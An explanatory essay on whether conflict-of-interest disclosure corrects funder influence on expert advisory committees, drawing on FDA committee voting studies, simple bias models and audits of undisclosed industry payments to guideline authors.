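# Whether disclosure rules correct for funder influence on expert advisory committees

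## How can a funder influence an expert committee, and what is disclosure supposed to do?

An advisory committee is a group of experts that a public body or company convenes for advice, which it may follow or reject. Drug regulators ask such committees whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, medical societies ask them how doctors should treat a disease, and governments ask them about toxic substances, earthquakes and artificial intelligence. Many people who know enough to answer have worked for, or taken research money from, a company that the answer will help or hurt. A *funder tie* is money or another benefit that links an adviser, or the adviser's institution, to a party with a stake in the advice.

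The usual response is *disclosure*, in which the adviser reports the tie to the convening body, the public or both, but keeps it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observed in *The Limits of Transparency*, a review of experiments on disclosure, that virtually every policy against conflicts of interest includes disclosure and that some consist of nothing else. Whether disclosure corrects the advice depends on how the money influences it.

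### Who sits on a committee, and who pays

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs many of the committees that advise the US federal government. Its definition of a committee, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*, covers boards, commissions, councils, panels and task forces. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees under the Act in the 2023 fiscal year, 264 of them at the Department of Health and Human Services. In 2020 the median committee had 16 members. The committees' advice is not binding, and a federal official makes the final decision.

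The agency that convenes a committee normally provides its staff and meeting room. It may also pay the members, though some receive only travel expenses. An expert who serves a few days a year still earns a living elsewhere, and the limits on outside income for regular civil servants generally do not apply.

The body that hosts a committee has funders too. The Institute of Medicine, then the medical arm of the US National Academies, paid for its study *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) with money from several private foundations and its own endowment. The book carries a notice that its opinions are not necessarily those of the organisations that supported it. A committee member's employer can also have a stake, even when the member has none. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) separates ties that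 benefit the individual from ties that benefit the institution, either through direct payment or through more demand for its services. A hospital that sells scans, for example, gains from a guideline that calls for more scanning.

A funder can also influence a committee through the studies the committee reads. The National Academies noted in the same book that university and government laboratories often make the basic discoveries in medicine, but that turning a discovery into a product usually depends on company money. The book cited an estimate of 15 years and more than $800 million for a new drug. A committee that judges a new drug can therefore expect to read trials that the drug's maker paid for.

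### The routes of influence

A funder can influence a committee before it meets by influencing who is appointed. US agency heads usually make the final decision on who joins their committees, but members of Congress, professional societies, current and former committee members and the general public can all suggest names. A funder that gets sympathetic experts nominated doesn't need to pay them. An expert who has long believed that a chemical is harmless will bring that belief to the committee and have no payment to disclose.

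A funder that can sway the wording of a committee's question can narrow its answer before the members meet. For a federal committee, the charter defines the mission, and a government official must approve each meeting's agenda. Lima and colleagues tell doctors to ask whether a guideline panel considered all the alternatives, and they reject placebos as a comparison because doctors don't choose between a drug and a placebo. A panel given too narrow a question can honestly report that a drug beats a placebo and leave out a better alternative because it wasn't asked about one.

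A committee can weigh only the evidence that exists, and a sponsor can influence that evidence. Whoever runs a clinical trial decides which patients may enter, what counts as success, whether to attribute a side effect to the drug, which statistical analysis to use and what to report. Outsiders seldom see these choices. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 book, treats this discretion as a factor that makes a conflict more severe. Even if each choice is defensible, together they may favour the sponsor. A sponsor can also decline to fund a trial that might produce unfavourable results, and that evidence would then be missing even for a committee whose members had no ties to the funder.

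A funder can also influence how members judge what they read. Many decisions in research and medicine are close calls, with plausible reasons on each side, so even a small influence can matter. The National Academies' committee expected the influence to grow with the value of the benefit and with the length and closeness of the relationship. It therefore worried more about a consulting contract that runs for years than about a single fee for a talk, and more about money that raises a person's own income than about money that a university receives and oversees. Lima and colleagues say it is uncertain how much such ties shift votes and recommendations in practice.

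Finally, an adviser who has taken nothing from a company may still hope to in the future. The definition of a conflict of interest that Lima and colleagues use covers any "past, current, or expected interest". Loewenstein and colleagues describe the clearest cases, which come from finance. Before the mortgage crisis, the issuers of mortgage-backed securities hired and fired the agencies that rated them, and the accounting firms that audited Enron and WorldCom also sold consulting services that they could have lost by giving an unfavorable audit. An expert on a committee is in a similar but less direct position if the company under review is a likely future client or employer. Disclosure forms are poor at detecting this kind of interest. Most of the policies that the Institute of Medicine's committee reviewed asked about current ties and those of the past year, and some also asked about ties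 under negotiation or expected within 12 months, but an adviser who only hopes for such a tie would have nothing to report.

A funder can influence a committee without anyone cheating. A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as income, risks influencing a judgement that the adviser has a duty to make on the merits. Saying that an adviser has a conflict is not a judgement of her character, and the conflict exists whether or not the interest affects her advice. The National Academies' committee drew on social science research which suggests that even small gifts can influence decisions, and that people may not notice the influence on themselves. An adviser who says that money would never sway her may therefore be sincere but mistaken. Investigating her motives would be intrusive and would probably still not give a clear picture.

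Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers know roughly how to discount a deliberate lie, but it is harder to adjust for an honest expert's slight bias, which Cain and Banker think is more common in medicine.

A list of members' ties reveals only some of the ways a funder can influence a committee. It can alert readers to the risk of bias in members' judgement and to some of the income they expect. But choosing members for their outlook, wording the committee's question and funding the research it reviews can all bias a report, even when its authors have nothing to declare.

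### Disclosure as a chain

Supporters of disclosure argue that readers who know about an adviser's tie to a funder can discount the advice, and that advisers who foresee the discount or the embarrassment may avoid the tie. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) explains that most medical journals ask authors for their ties for the first reason. Loewenstein and colleagues point to earlier research on health and safety warnings, where any benefits came more often from changed behaviour by those who had to disclose than from the people who read the disclosures. Disclosure is a limited deterrent for committee members, because an expert cannot undo consulting she did before she was invited.

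Discounting works only if five things happen: the adviser reports the tie, someone checks the report, the convening body publishes it, the person using the advice reads it, and that person adjusts by the right amount. If each step happened nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would happen about six times in ten.

Each link can fail in ordinary ways. The National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, another chapter of the 2009 book, calls disclosure essential but insufficient and gives examples. US rules at the time let publicly funded health researchers leave out payments they expected to total no more than $10,000 over the next 12 months. Some professional societies asked their officers and committee members a single open question, while others listed the kinds of relationship one by one. The National Academies committee found no peer-reviewed study of how anyone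 monitored or enforced disclosure rules, and journals generally relied on authors to be forthright. A published disclosure may also be too vague to use. The committee gave the example of a $200,000 contract reported as worth "over $20,000." Long disclosures make the important items hard to find among trivial ones.

Disclosure to the convening body can also allow officials to act on the tie so that readers don't have to. The same chapter describes this process in six steps. Officials obtain the disclosure, decide whether the tie amounts to a conflict, and decide whether the person must give up either the tie or the task. If neither is necessary, they write a plan to manage the conflict. They then monitor what happens and respond to breaches. Removing the tie comes early in this sequence, but in the committee's experience institutions often treated it as a last resort.

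### How much should the reader subtract?

Suppose that every other link holds. The last one is still a problem, and a little algebra shows why. Let an adviser report a number, say a safety score out of 100, and write the advice *A* as

*A* = *T* + *b* + *e*

where *T* is the true score, *b* is the bias that comes from the tie, and *e* is noise, the honest error that any adviser makes, which averages zero. The reader sees *A* and learns that the adviser has a tie. She does not learn *b*. What she can do is estimate the average bias of advisers with ties, *m*, and subtract it. Her remaining error is then (*b* − *m*) + *e*. Over many advisers with ties this averages zero, so the discount does remove the average bias. It leaves the variance of *b*, the spread of bias from one adviser to the next, exactly as it was.

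In an invented example, advisers with funder ties inflate their scores by 0 to 20 points, spread evenly around an average of 10, with no random error. A reader who subtracts 10 from each score makes the unbiased adviser's score 10 points too low and leaves the most biased adviser's 10 points too high. With a pass mark of 60, following this rule correctly can still lead to the wrong decision. If the unbiased adviser accurately gives a product 65, the reader lowers the score to 55 and fails it. If the most biased adviser gives 75 to a product that deserves 55, the reader lowers the score to 65 and passes it.

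The discount still halves her typical error, from 10 points to 5, compared with doing nothing. But that improvement depends on how bias is spread among the advisers with ties. If half of them had no bias and the other half were 20 points high, the average would again be 10, and subtracting it would make every report wrong by 10 points, so her typical error would be no smaller than before. Some critics complain that disclosure draws attention from the merits of the work to the biography of its author. In the model, this effect is the 10 points subtracted from an unbiased adviser's report.

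Better information about the tie helps if it predicts the bias. Suppose small payments go with a bias of 0 to 10 points and large ones with a bias of 10 to 20. A reader who knows the size of the payment can subtract 5 or 15 and never be wrong by more than 5. This is a good reason to ask for the nature, duration and value of a tie, as the National Academies' committee recommended, and not just whether one exists. In practice, few readers know even roughly what *m* is. Don Moore, one of the researchers behind the early experiments, said in the trade article *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that the reader may guess that the tie had some influence, "but to what extent?" Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people without a mental model of how advisers behave may ignore the disclosure. People also tend to *anchor*, which means they start from the number they heard and adjust too little.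 A reader who subtracts 4 points instead of 10 leaves the average report 6 points too high.

Correcting for bias is harder with a committee, because the reader usually sees only a joint conclusion and a list of ties. Suppose four of 16 members have ties that bias their views by an average of 10 points. If the conclusion is a plain average of all the members' views, the reader should deduct 2.5 points. If one of the four drafted the text, or the other members deferred to one of the four who knew the product best, 2.5 points is too little, but the reader can't tell this from the list of ties.

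The model also holds *b* fixed, but disclosure may change it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that advisers who have disclosed a conflict can feel free to exaggerate more. Even knowing *b* exactly might not help the reader. In a formal model where the expert must reveal the bias itself, Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found many scenarios where both sides do better if the bias stays hidden, because the more biased expert then communicates more precisely. The result concerns idealised players, but it rules out the assumption that more disclosure always means better advice.

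Here, a rule *corrects for* funder influence if it leads the convening body to act on the same conclusion it would have acted on without that influence, in the particular case and not only on average over many cases. A discount that removes *m* but leaves the spread is a partial correction. A rule that tells people about the tie without changing what they conclude is not a correction, although it may be worth having for other reasons.

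### The alternatives to disclosure

Robertson's *Biased Advice* describes remedies ranging from outright bans on conflicting interests to disclosure mandates, and adds that their comparative effectiveness is poorly understood. Besides disclosure, most of what committees do about conflicts falls into four categories. *Recusal* is a member's withdrawal from a particular discussion or vote because of a tie to an interested party. A *waiver* is official permission for a member with a disqualifying tie to take part anyway. *Exclusion* is a rule that bars people with specified ties from membership. *Balanced membership* means choosing members so that differing interests or viewpoints are all represented.

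US law mixes these approaches, sometimes on one committee. Some members serve as special government employees, temporary officials who work no more than 130 days a year, file financial disclosures and owe the government their own best judgement. Others serve as representatives of an industry, a union or a campaign group. Agencies expect representatives to be biased and do not review them for conflicts of interest. The statute behind the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines gives three seats to lawyers, at least one of whom must have experience representing people injured by vaccines and at least one representing the manufacturers.

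## Do committees with funder ties reach different conclusions?

How much a reader should discount an adviser's report depends on how large the bias usually is. Researchers have tried to measure this bias mostly in medicine, especially on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Committee members vote on the record, and an official reads out their financial ties at the start of the meeting. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, found such a statement at 220 of the 221 drug committee meetings they studied, held from 2001 to 2004. Any effect of ties on these votes therefore occurred despite some disclosure, although before 2002 the official often said only that a member had a waiver.

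### Pooling the medical evidence

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies that compared medical advice from sources with and without financial ties to drug or device makers. It used the *relative risk*, which here is the share of recommendations that were favourable where there were ties, divided by the share where there were none. A value of 1 means no difference. For advisory committees, the relative risk was 1.20, based on four studies covering 629 reports. A committee counted as having ties if at least one member had one.

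They also calculated that 7.7 reports from committees with ties would contain, on average, one more favourable recommendation than 7.7 reports from committees without ties, a gap of about 13 percentage points. Together, the two figures imply that committees without ties backed the product roughly 65% of the time, and committees with ties roughly 78%.

Chance can produce a gap like this in a sample of a few hundred reports. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data if chance is the only source of error, runs from 0.99 to 1.45. Its lower end is just below 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual convention. But this doesn't show that ties make no difference. The data fit a 45% higher rate of favourable reports about as well as they fit no difference, and they fit an increase of about 20% better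 than either.

Individual votes give a more precise estimate because there are so many more of them. Across three studies and 17,816 votes, members with ties voted for the product 1.14 times as often as members without (interval 1.07 to 1.21). The reviewers also pooled committee reports with clinical guidelines, opinion pieces and unsystematic literature reviews, and got a relative risk of 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44). That interval excludes 1, but the reviewers had not planned this analysis in advance. It is also better evidence about medical experts in general than about committees, because it includes opinion pieces, where the estimate was much higher and very uncertain (2.62, interval 0.91 to 7.55).

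A confidence interval also doesn't account for *confounding*, a difference between the compared groups, other than the ties, that could explain the result. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of the 21 studies had not dealt with it adequately. Suppose companies hire more consultants in cancer medicine than elsewhere, and cancer committees are more willing to approve drugs because their patients have few other options. Committees with ties would then approve more drugs even if no member's tie affected a vote, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around a misleading number. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. If the money were responsible, one might also expect committees and author groups in which most people had ties to be more favourable than those in which a minority did. The reviewers found no sign of this, though they had few data for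 the comparison.

### Comparing members of the same committee

Lurie and colleagues reduced the confounding by comparing people who voted on the same drug at the same meeting. Of their 221 meetings, 76 included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific product. At 34 of these everyone voted the same way, so there was nothing to compare, and at others nobody had a tie. In the remaining 23 meetings, members with any tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as colleagues without one (1.03 to 1.17). Peter Lurie, testifying for the consumer group CSPI (2024), still described the relationship as "small".

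Unexpectedly, members with ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, were if anything less likely to vote for the drug (0.74), although this figure came from only 11 meetings and had a wide interval (0.39 to 1.39). Members with ties to the sponsor's competitors were more likely to vote for it (1.20, interval 1.12 to 1.28), even though they would seem to have a reason to vote no. The FDA replied that members were voting against their own financial interests, and took this as evidence that money did not taint the votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that members with ties to any drug company might be friendly to the industry as a whole. They also thought the FDA's screening might have kept out the members with the most worrying ties to sponsors.

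The FDA then commissioned a larger version of the study. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, extended the period to early 2008, added committees on devices and biological products such as vaccines, and analysed 172 meetings. The pattern was similar but weaker, with relative risks of 0.85 for sponsor ties (0.66 to 1.10) and 1.13 for competitor ties (0.98 to 1.29). They also simulated members with competitor ties voting yes at the same rate as the untied members at their own meeting. This gave about 82 yes votes, with a plausible range of 72 to 93, compared with the 95 those members actually cast.

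Both studies counted a member with ties to the sponsor and to a competitor in both groups, although it is unclear which vote would have served that member's interests. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated these members from those with an *exclusive tie*, meaning a tie to the sponsor but to none of its competitors. It also used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011.

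She compared members' odds of voting yes, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of members with no ties, and those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds of members with no ties, but this difference was not statistically significant.

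In an interview with Relias Media, Pham-Kanter offered two explanations for the last result. One is that an expert with several clients depends less on any one of them. The other is that experts whom several companies want may already be more knowledgeable or more sceptical than others. She also worried that a doctor who knew about the finding might collect extra ties to look unbiased.

The difference between exclusive and multiple ties is uncertain. Confidence intervals roughly reconstructed from the published p-values are about 1.04 to 2.1 for exclusive ties and about 0.8 to 1.75 for ties to both sides. The second interval contains 1.49, the estimate for exclusive ties, so members with ties to both sides may lean towards the sponsor just as much as members with exclusive ties. The same method gives about 1.6 to 15 for advisory boards, which is good evidence of a difference but leaves its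 size very uncertain. Because Pham-Kanter tested many kinds of tie, the largest estimate is probably too high.

Pham-Kanter's result also differs from that of the FDA's commissioned study. If untied members vote yes 60% of the time, her odds ratio of 1.49 equals a relative risk of about 1.15, just above the range that Ackerley and colleagues found for sponsor ties. Ackerley and colleagues combined exclusive and multiple ties, which may explain part of the difference. They also used only one question per meeting, while Pham-Kanter used 1,168 questions. The 2020 review's agreement with Pham-Kanter does not settle the matter, because the review includes studies by Lurie, Ackerley and Pham-Kanter herself.

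All of these researchers relied largely on ties that members had reported. Unreported ties would put some members with ties in the group without them, making the difference between the groups look smaller. The researchers also studied only members who were allowed to vote. The FDA had already excluded people whose ties it considered too serious, so the estimates describe the bias that remained after screening. The ties were often modest. Ackerley and colleagues found that 81% of disclosed consulting arrangements with sponsors were worth $10,000 or less.

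### From votes to results

A member who leans towards a drug doesn't necessarily change what the committee recommends. The ratio Lurie and colleagues reported compares individual votes, though they wrote that each person with a tie made the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug. On a panel of twelve where each member has a 60% chance of voting yes, raising one member's chance by a tenth, to 66%, raises the chance of a favourable majority by just over one percentage point.

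The same arithmetic works for Pham-Kanter's larger odds ratios. A 60% chance of a yes vote means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 1.49 gives 2.24, or a chance of about 69%. Multiplying them by 4.97 gives 7.46, or a chance of about 88%. The first increase, about 9 percentage points, is close to the estimate she gave at a conference panel. AJMC reported that she put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points.

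Suppose that two of the twelve members have such ties, that everyone votes independently, and that a favourable recommendation needs seven votes. Twelve members is realistic, because Ackerley and colleagues found an average of 12.4 at a meeting. Two with ties is on the high side, because The Milbank Quarterly's press release for Pham-Kanter's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) put the median share of people with any reported tie at about 13%, or one or two in twelve, and many of those ties were to competitors.

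| Chance that an untied member votes yes | With an exclusive tie | On the sponsor's advisory board | Results changed by two exclusive ties | Results changed by two advisory-board members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 83% | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% | 4% | 12% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If the base rate of votes for the drug is 60%, two members with exclusive ties change the result at about one meeting in 25, and two members of the sponsor's advisory board change it at about one in eight. When the evidence strongly favours the drug, these members almost never change the result, because the drug would have won anyway. Many real votes are one-sided. In a study commissioned by the FDA, nearly half of the votes at meetings where members had ties were unanimous.

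Two exclusive ties account for only about 4 points of the 13-point gap between committees with and without ties. The rest is more likely due to chance and confounding than to tied members persuading their colleagues, because neither Lurie nor Ackerley found a significant relationship between the share of members with ties and how the committee voted.

Ties matter most when the vote is close and many members have them. Both were true of a 2005 FDA meeting on the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Voters who had received consulting fees from one or more of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for voters without ties. Without the tied members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues cite a newspaper report that ten voters had ties. If all ten voted on each drug, about 28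 of their 30 votes were in favour. The members without ties must have backed one drug by a wide margin, because 56% of their votes were favourable overall even though they didn't give the other two drugs a majority. Their votes on those two were close enough for the ten tied members to decide the outcome.

In Lurie's sample, at least one voter had a tie at 43 of the 76 meetings with a usable vote. Removing those voters would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4, but it would not have reversed any recommendation. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that none of the results at 221 meetings would have changed. This overstates how many meetings were tested, since most of the 221 had no usable vote. The painkiller meeting fell outside Lurie's study because it took place in 2005, and it wouldn't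 have counted anyway, because the FDA classed it as a meeting on a general topic and not on a specific product. The best-known test of whether ties change results therefore left out general meetings, where ties were more common. At those meetings, 34% of the members and consultants attending had a tie, compared with 23% at product meetings.

Much of the split of 31 meetings to 8 is a by-product of the method, so it is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If a committee votes 12 to 0 and three of the members have ties, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to 9, and the meeting counts as "less favourable" even though every member voted the same way. Ackerley and colleagues repeated the test excluding unanimous votes. In that test, removing members with ties to the sponsor made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

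Excluding every member with a tie changed 7 of 139 results, although six of the seven involved an evenly split vote, either before or after the exclusion. Four of the changes went against the product and three went in its favour. The only outright reversal concerned FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine. In May 2007 a committee voted 9 to 6 that its benefits would exceed its risks in children aged one to four with no history of wheezing. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have voted the other way. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on later research that also found little practical effect on outcomes.

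At most of these meetings, then, there was no change in the recommendation for a disclosure rule to correct. But officials can't know in advance which meetings will be close. A few extra votes may also mislead an agency that treats 10 to 2 as stronger support than 7 to 5, even when the majority stays the same.

### Bias or expertise?

Members with funder ties might also vote yes more often because they know more. Companies want advice from leading specialists, and a specialist may support a drug because she can see that it works. In a report on FDA committees, the Searle Civil Justice Institute noted that commentators inside and outside the agency had warned that strict limits on members with ties could make the agency's decisions worse.

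A simple voting model shows how far this explanation can go. Let *p* be the share of drugs that deserve a yes vote, and let *a* be the chance that a member judges a drug correctly, whether it is good or bad. The member's overall rate of yes votes is

*Y* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

The first term represents the good drugs that the member recognises, and the second represents the bad drugs that the member mistakes for good ones. Better judgement increases the first and reduces the second. If half of the drugs deserve approval, these effects cancel out and experts cast no more yes votes than anyone else. Expertise increases the number of yes votes only when more than half of the drugs deserve approval.

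Suppose that 80% of the drugs are good. Untied members who are right two-thirds of the time will vote yes on 60% of drugs. Tied members who are unbiased but right 82% of the time will vote yes on 69%, which is the gap that Pham-Kanter's ratio for exclusive ties implies. But a biased member with no extra knowledge could also reach 69% by backing 75% of the good drugs and 45% of the bad ones, whereas the unbiased tied member backs only 18% of the bad ones. To distinguish between these two members, a researcher would need to know which drugs turned out to be good, as well as the vote totals.

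Even here, the expertise explanation needs generous assumptions. If 80% of the drugs are good, someone who voted yes every time would be right more often than the untied members in the example. For advisory boards, the assumptions are hard to believe. For knowledge alone to explain a rise from 60% to 88%, at least 88% of the drugs would have to deserve approval, and the untied members, whom the FDA also chose for their expertise, would have to be right only 60 to 63% of the time. The model assumes members are equally likely to misjudge good and bad drugs, and relaxing that assumption would make the expertise explanation somewhat more plausible. The uncertainty in the estimate helps the explanation more, because the true effect of advisory-board service could be much smaller than 4.97.

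If members with ties vote yes more often because companies seek out knowledgeable experts, then members hired by both the sponsor and its competitors, who should be among the most knowledgeable, should vote yes at least as often as members with an exclusive tie. Pham-Kanter's estimate for them is lower, but the intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence. In the *Relias Media* interview she also said that biased voting was most strongly associated with advisory-board seats and ownership stakes, where people had the most to gain. Both findings fit financial interest better than knowledge.

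A company may also invite people onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drugs. The payment would then reflect the committee member's opinion rather than cause it, and giving up the payment wouldn't change the vote. None of these studies can rule out this explanation, because the ties weren't assigned at random. Disclosure could still help if it's correct, since readers would learn something about which way the member leaned.

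### The people and studies behind the vote

Later work on members has not produced a clearer answer. Researchers have also studied members who have only the appearance of a conflict, as in *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017). In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026) reviewed 18 studies covering committee meetings from 1997 to 2022. They described the evidence that ties affect members' votes as mixed, with some studies finding no significant association.

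The association was consistent and much stronger among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties were more likely to testify in favour of the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. If 60% of untied speakers supported a product, these ratios would put support among tied speakers at between 82% and 90%. The review found that about a quarter of speakers disclosed a tie. A more recent analysis, reported by PharmaVoice, found disclosed ties in 43% of 1,481 testimonies over nine years. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose their ties but doesn't require it, so the true share of speakers with ties could be higher.

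Much of this association probably arises because sponsors choose speakers who already agree with them, not because funding changes speakers' minds. Lurie and colleagues found 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting, and companies have little reason to fly in critics. They also found 32 testimonies from patient groups that acknowledged money from a company with a stake in the meeting. Speakers have no vote, but the committee hears them before it votes, and sponsors can use them to make support among patients look wider than it is. The problem extends to some committee members. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives who are active in organisations that drug companies fund.

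Comparing tied and untied members also misses any influence that affects both. If a sponsor's trials make its drug look better than it is, and this shifts every member's judgement by the same amount, the shift cancels out in the comparison, leaving only the bias from the tie. A study could therefore find no difference between the two groups even though every member had been misled.

The evidence linking funding to research results is at least as strong as the evidence on committee votes. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite two reviews from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research. In the first, which covered mainly clinical trials, studies with industry funding reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies (1.19 to 1.51). The second covered systematic reviews, which are meant to summarise all the research on a question. Those with industry funding or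 with authors who had financial ties reached favourable conclusions 1.98 times as often as others (1.26 to 3.11). Some of the difference between trials could arise without bias, since companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they expect to succeed. That explanation works less well for systematic reviews, because they summarise existing research.

Reviews of passive smoking are an extreme example of the same problem outside medicine. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews of whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Industry links still predicted the conclusion after Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year of publication and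 peer-review status. A committee that relied on those 31 reviews would have been misinformed about the science.

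## How many ties stay undisclosed?

The more common unreported ties are, the more they distort the FDA voting studies. If a share *u* of the members with no reported ties actually have them, and those ties have the same effect as reported ones, the measured gap in voting is (1 − *u*) times the true gap. With *u* at 30%, a true gap of 13 percentage points would be measured as about 9. Estimating *u* requires finding the ties that members didn't declare.

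### Checking declarations against payment records

To find undisclosed ties, researchers usually take the declarations of everyone named on a guideline or committee and check them against a record that someone else keeps. The best-known record is Open Payments, a US government database of what drug and device companies give to doctors. It covers anything worth more than $10, according to *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* (Lexchin, 2026), a review of research on doctors' ties to industry. Brian Piper, who has co-written several studies that use the database, says in *Ethics Concerns over Undisclosed Conflicts in Psychiatric Guidelines* that looking someone up takes less than two minutes.

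Records elsewhere are less complete. Danish doctors need official permission to take a drug company's money, and the medicines authority publishes their names. But the Danish list used in *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) gave no amounts, left out one-off lecture fees and conference expenses, and dropped each tie as soon as it ended. The Japanese database used in *Financial conflicts of interest among authors of clinical practice guidelines for diabetes* (Murayama, 2024) holds lecturing, consulting and writing fees from the members of one trade association. Industry associations run most of the national registers, and many let doctors opt out. Lexchin cites an estimate that companies in the United Kingdom report only 55% of payments and other benefits at an individual level.

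Researchers can also compare what the same person declared in different papers. In *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Shnier, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) found 48 authors who had worked on more than one Canadian guideline, 20 of whom had declared different ties in different places. Some may have been hiding ties, but others may have signed a new contract between guidelines or reported to a journal with different disclosure rules.

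All these methods miss a job that a company has only hinted at. They can also count trivial payments. Lexchin reports that 57% of eligible US doctors received at least one payment from a drug company between 2013 and 2022, and many payments are for meals. An author with an "undisclosed payment" may therefore have a large consulting contract or may only have accepted a meal.

### How often authors leave ties out

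Bindslev and colleagues checked 254 doctors who had written 45 Danish guidelines on drug treatment and found that 135 (53%) had a tie to a drug company, most often as a consultant, advisory board member or employee. Only one guideline carried a disclosure statement. It covered three of its four authors, all of whom had ties, so the other 132 doctors with ties had disclosed nothing to readers. When the researchers searched further for 30 of the other 119 doctors, they found ties for three. If that rate held for the rest, about 58% of all the doctors would have ties.

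This shows how little readers learned, but it is weak evidence that the authors hid anything. Only six of the 14 medical societies involved had a manual for guideline writers, and none of the manuals included a policy on conflicts of interest. Bindslev and colleagues thought the lack of a policy might explain why so little was disclosed, and noted that US guidelines contained more disclosures.

Writers on guidelines often quote a lower figure. Lima and colleagues cite a 2019 systematic review as finding that 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. Lexchin explains that this number comes from the ten studies, out of 37, that had data on undisclosed payments. Because it is a share of all authors, including those without ties, the rate of nondisclosure among authors with ties must be higher.

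Lexchin also describes a check of 270 US doctors who wrote 20 guidelines published in 2020. Of the 169 who declared no ties, 101 (60%) had received industry payments. Only four doctors accurately disclosed a tie. Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, found nearly the same for eye-care guidelines, where 81 of the 149 doctors who declared nothing (54%) had payments on the register. Both shares are close to the 57% for US doctors in general. The comparison is rough because the general figure covers ten years, but it suggests that a reader learns very little from a declaration of "none" about whether a doctor has ever taken industry money.

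The rate of undisclosed ties depends heavily on which ties readers needed to know about. Among 318 Danish authors of drug trials, also in Lexchin's review, 13% had undisclosed ties to the trial's sponsor or the maker of the drug being tested, 25% to a competitor, and 43% to any drug manufacturer. The 13% figure is the fairest measure of serious omissions, but it may be too narrow, because committee members in the FDA studies who had ties to competitors were also somewhat more likely to vote for the drug.

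None of these rates is a direct substitute for *u* in the FDA studies. For the 2020 guidelines, *u* would be 60% only if a free lunch swayed a vote as much as a consulting contract. The FDA also screens its committee members, while many guideline writers face no comparable check.

### When no one asks, or no one acts

Some non-disclosure is easy to fix. Shnier and colleagues report that after Germany's association of medical societies introduced new disclosure rules in 2010, the share of guidelines with disclosures rose from 8% to 95% in 2011. Elsewhere there was little sign of improvement. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (*Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 2016) found a statement about committee members' ties in 51% of 290 guidelines from 2012. Bastian (*Nondisclosure of Financial Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*,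 2016) pointed out that earlier researchers had found about the same rate in 2004 and 2010. Even a published statement may not help readers if they can't tell whose ties it describes. Saito, Ozaki and colleagues (*Evaluation of Pharmaceutical Company Payments and Conflict of Interest Disclosures*, 2019) studied six Japanese cancer guidelines and found that 78% of guideline authors had received company payments. Only the breast cancer guideline published disclosures that readers could match to individuals.

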